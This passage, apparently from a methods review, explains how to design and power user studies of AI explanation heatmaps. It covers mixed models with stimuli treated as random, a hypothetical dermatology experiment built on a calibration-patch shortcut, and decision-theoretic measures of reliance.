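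The analysis should treat both the people and the pictures as samples, because a claim about heatmaps usually concerns other people and other pictures too. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends mixed models for this purpose. For participant $i$ and picture $j$, such a model could be

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + u_i + v_j + w_j T_i$$

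where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a right decision, and $T_i$ is 1 if the participant sees heatmaps and 0 otherwise. The average effect of the heatmap is $\beta_1$. The term $u_i$ allows for differences in skill between people, $v_j$ for differences in difficulty between pictures, and $w_j$ for heatmaps that help more on some pictures than on others.

Some recent studies treat pictures or other test items as a sample. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), on explanations for clinical decisions, compared statistical models with and without terms for images and participants, and found that the model needed both. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes terms like $u_i$ and $v_j$, which account for skill and difficulty. But $w_j$ matters most when every group judges the same pictures, because difficulty then affects all the groups equally, while a chance selection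 of pictures on which the heatmap helps can still produce a false result.

### How many people and how many pictures

In the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who saw only the label and the confidence score had an average accuracy of 72.44%, with a standard deviation of 8.25 points between people. The number of participants needed in each of two groups is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

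where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference to detect. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The number 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that a study has an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is $\delta$. With $\sigma$ = 8.25, a difference of 6 points needs about 30 people per group, while a difference of 3 points needs about 119. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

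Nguyen and colleagues had slightly more than 30 people per group. Their Grad-CAM group was half a point more accurate than the control group on ImageNet, which is compatible with a true lead of up to about 4 points. They showed that any advantage of Grad-CAM over the control was small, but they could not rule one out.

Researchers can also reduce the spread in people's scores by showing each person more pictures. Each participant judged 30 pictures, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8.2 points among equally skilled people who are right 72% of the time. Nearly all of the observed spread was therefore probably noise from using so few pictures. With 60 pictures each, the spread would fall to about 5.8 points, and 60 people per group would be enough to detect a 3-point difference, as long as participants didn't get tired.

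These calculations apply only to the pictures in the study. Suppose a heatmap has no effect on average, but raises accuracy on some pictures and lowers it on others, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 15 points. A study with $m$ pictures may by chance include too many of the pictures on which it helps. The uncertainty of the estimated effect, as a variance, is then

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

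Adding participants shrinks only the first term. The table covers studies in which each participant judges 30 pictures, either the same 30 as everyone else or 30 drawn at random from a pool of 300.

| People per group | Smallest detectable effect, 30 pictures | Smallest detectable effect, 300 pictures | False positives with 30 pictures if the analysis ignores differences between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
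| 30 | 9.7 points | 6.4 points | 23% |
| 119 | 8.2 points | 3.9 points | 48% |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 2.6 points | 79% |

With 30 pictures, going from 119 people to 1,000 barely improves a correct analysis. It makes an incorrect one worse, because even a small effect of which pictures happened to be chosen then looks significant. The 15 points are invented, but the problem is general. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false positive rate can rise to 100% as researchers add participants. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, report that the false positive rate often exceeds 50% under realistic conditions. They recommend using many stimuli or giving different participants different ones.

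A correct analysis can't make up for too few stimuli. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) used only nine scenarios, and the researchers did not treat them as a sample, partly because doing so might have reduced statistical power. That choice made an effect easier to detect, but it limits the result to those scenarios.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, suggest at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 people who each respond to 40 stimuli. Thirty people who each judge 30 pictures provide only 900. The rule is for reaction times, and a right or wrong answer usually carries less information, so studies of heatmaps may need more than 1,600.

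Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations. He also recommends showing the result for every stimulus, because an average can hide large differences between them. In one experiment, people chose Black partners for a task 22% of the time when the partners adopted one pose and 23% when they adopted another. But for individual partners, the pose raised or lowered the rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points.

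A few carefully chosen pictures may be enough to test why heatmaps mislead people, such as pairs that differ only in whether a leash is visible. A hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps will help with next year's X-rays needs a large, representative sample of X-rays. Plotting the results by picture is useful in both cases because heatmaps with no average effect may still help with one kind of picture.

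### A study of a skin-lesion classifier

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that a certain heatmap method helps clinicians rely on a skin-lesion classifier only as much as is warranted. They could use a realistic shortcut from *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021). In the image collection used in that study, coloured calibration patches appear in 46% of the 19,298 benign pictures and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The study's classifier partly relied on the patches, and it missed significantly more cancers when Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant pictures.

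The researchers start with pictures that have no patches and train two networks. For the flawed network, they paste patches onto half of the benign training pictures. For the sound network, they paste patches onto half of the training pictures in each class, so that patches are unrelated to the diagnosis. They then add patches to new malignant pictures that each network had classified correctly, excluding any where the patch would cover the lesion. The added patches should switch at least 85% of the flawed network's predictions to "benign", but fewer than 10% of the sound network's.

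About 480 clinicians who regularly examine skin take part, roughly as many as the 457 in the pneumonia experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The researchers randomly assign them to eight groups of 60, one for each combination of the two networks and the four displays. In the control groups, clinicians who judge the flawed network see heatmaps from the sound one, and vice versa. These heatmaps look just as professional and lack only the information that distinguishes the networks. The researchers explain the swap to all participants afterwards.

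Each clinician judges 60 lesions from a pool of 300. The network's predictions are right for 40 of the 60 and wrong for 20, and the clinicians know this. Patches are equally common in the pictures for both networks, and nobody mentions them. For each lesion, the clinician decides whether to recommend a biopsy, then sees the prediction and the rest of the display, and decides again. The payment rule, which the clinicians also know, counts a missed melanoma as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

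After the last lesion, the clinicians decide whether another clinic should use the network. They earn a bonus if their decision fits the network's accuracy on that clinic's pictures, in which patches are equally common beside benign and malignant lesions. They describe any faults they noticed and rate their trust only after making this decision.

If the spread between clinicians resembles that in the ImageNet experiment, and heatmap effects vary between pictures by 15 points as before, this study could detect an accuracy difference of about 4 points. It would be much worse at detecting differences in the final decision about the network, because each clinician makes that decision only once. With 60 people per group, only a difference of about 26 points or more would be easy to detect. A pilot should check these assumptions.

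The researchers also have to state the smallest benefit that would matter, say 3 points of accuracy. A confidence interval from −5 to 7 points would not be statistically significant, but it would leave open the possibility of a benefit that large. An interval from −1 to 2 points would rule it out.

| Result | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|
| With real heatmaps, clinicians reject the flawed network more often than with control heatmaps, accept the sound one as often as before, and follow fewer of the mistakes that patches cause | Supports it |
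| Real and control heatmaps help equally | Weakens it, because the benefit doesn't depend on what the heatmap shows about the network |
| Clinicians with real heatmaps reject both networks more often | Weakens it, because the heatmaps make them suspicious in general |
| Trust ratings differ between the networks, but decisions do not | Weakens it, because clinicians don't act on the difference |
| The interval rules out a useful benefit, or clinicians reliably follow more of the mistakes that patches cause | Refutes it for this method and task |

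Even a supportive result would apply only to one pair of networks and one visible shortcut. Training several pairs, each from different starting weights, would show whether the result holds across training runs. Shortcuts such as a blur or a colour tint would need a separate study.

### How much a perfect user could gain

If heatmaps fail in such a study, the cause may be the heatmaps themselves, the participants, or a task that left little room for improvement. Researchers can use decision theory to help separate these causes by comparing participants with an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the same information.

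Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They distinguish reliance loss, the points people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, the points they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

In the earlier invented example of 100 pictures, people and the AI disagreed on 30. The AI was right on 20 of those, and people were right on the other 10. An ideal user who could always tell who was right would follow the AI on those 20 and get 90 of the 100 pictures right, missing only the 10 that both got wrong. A user who always followed the AI would get 80 right.

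| | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people followed the AI | 13 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Pictures people got right | 77 | 77 |
| Pictures an ideal user would get right by following the AI equally often | 83 | 89 |
| Reliance loss | 7 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 12 |

Guo, Wu and colleagues divide these losses by the most that combining the person and the AI could gain, here 90 − 80 = 10 pictures. The heatmap brought people's overall reliance close to the ideal level but made them worse at choosing when to follow the AI, and the two effects cancelled out. A researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that the heatmap did nothing and miss the more useful next step that the losses suggest, finding out why people with heatmaps follow the AI's mistakes.

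Guo, Ustun and Hullman extend the approach to ask, before any experiment, how much an explanation could achieve. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ when the truth is $s$. The most that information $X$, such as an X-ray, could add is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid X\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action for each patient, and the second is the average result of choosing the best single action for everyone. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that $\Delta$ is about 0.12, a gain of roughly 25%, so better decisions are at least possible. If $\Delta$ were close to zero, testing any explanation would have little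 point.

They also prove that a heatmap has no value to a perfectly rational user who already sees the picture and the prediction and knows how reliable the model is for every kind of picture. The heatmap is computed from the picture and the prediction, so it can't add information about the patient. It could still help imperfect people notice what is already there, and a buyer who doesn't know that a network relies on patches could learn something about the network from it.

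The next measurement is how much of $\Delta$ people already achieve without explanations. In the hotel-review study, people without explanations were poor judges, so there was a lot to gain. In another study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected, and accuracy with them changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that a small pilot without explanations could have predicted this.

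Applying these calculations to pictures is harder. Every picture is unique, so a naive estimate of the ideal user's performance would match each picture to its correct answer and come out perfect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases and check the estimate on cases they had set aside. The result then depends on the grouping. If a melanoma and a harmless mole fall into the same group, the calculation assumes the ideal user can't tell them apart, although a dermatologist might. The payoffs can also be controversial, because someone has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer.

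### How often researchers test explanations with people

Few papers come close to these standards, because few involve people at all. Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% comes from a keyword search, in which only 253 papers mentioned something like user feedback or human evaluation in the title or abstract. Of these, 128 included a test with people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included "user test" and "user evaluation" but not "user study", the term Nguyen and colleagues use for their experiment in their abstract. Suh and colleagues accept that the search was imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would come to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had an evaluation with users. The surveys used different methods, and papers at those conferences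 may be better than average, but by any of these counts most papers had no such test.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Researchers often did not disclose the participants' expertise or their own relationship to the participants. Many tests asked little more than whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. According to the table of claims at the start of this section, those questions show only that people like the explanation.

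### Ratings as a first screen

Ratings are still useful because they are cheap. Mohseni and colleagues paid $40 in total for 2,800 ratings, including practice. Ventura and colleagues paid £7.20 per participant, or about £3,000 before bonuses, and clinicians would cost far more. Testing ten heatmap methods with 119 people per method would take 1,190 participants, plus the comparison groups. Using ratings to narrow the list to three methods first would reduce the 1,190 to 357.

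A quick screen can also reveal problems that computed scores would miss. Raters may say that a colour scale hides the lesion, or that they can't tell which region a heatmap marks. It makes sense to fix such problems before asking dermatologists for their time.

A screen may discard a useful method. After a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their heatmaps seemed too noisy to help users. That was reasonable for photographs of everyday objects, but in the experiment on predicting a classifier's answers, the plain gradient was one of the best methods for leaves, where the evidence lay in fine details. A screen based on ratings could also select a method that outlines the object neatly but hides the shortcut.

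Researchers can reduce this risk by first running tests that need no participants, such as planting a patch in an image and checking whether the heatmap changes. Raters should then see pictures like those in the final study and answer a question about whether they can read the heatmap, such as which region it marks, rather than one about how much they trust the model. Researchers should drop a method only if most raters can't answer, and should not choose among the rest by how well they scored with raters.
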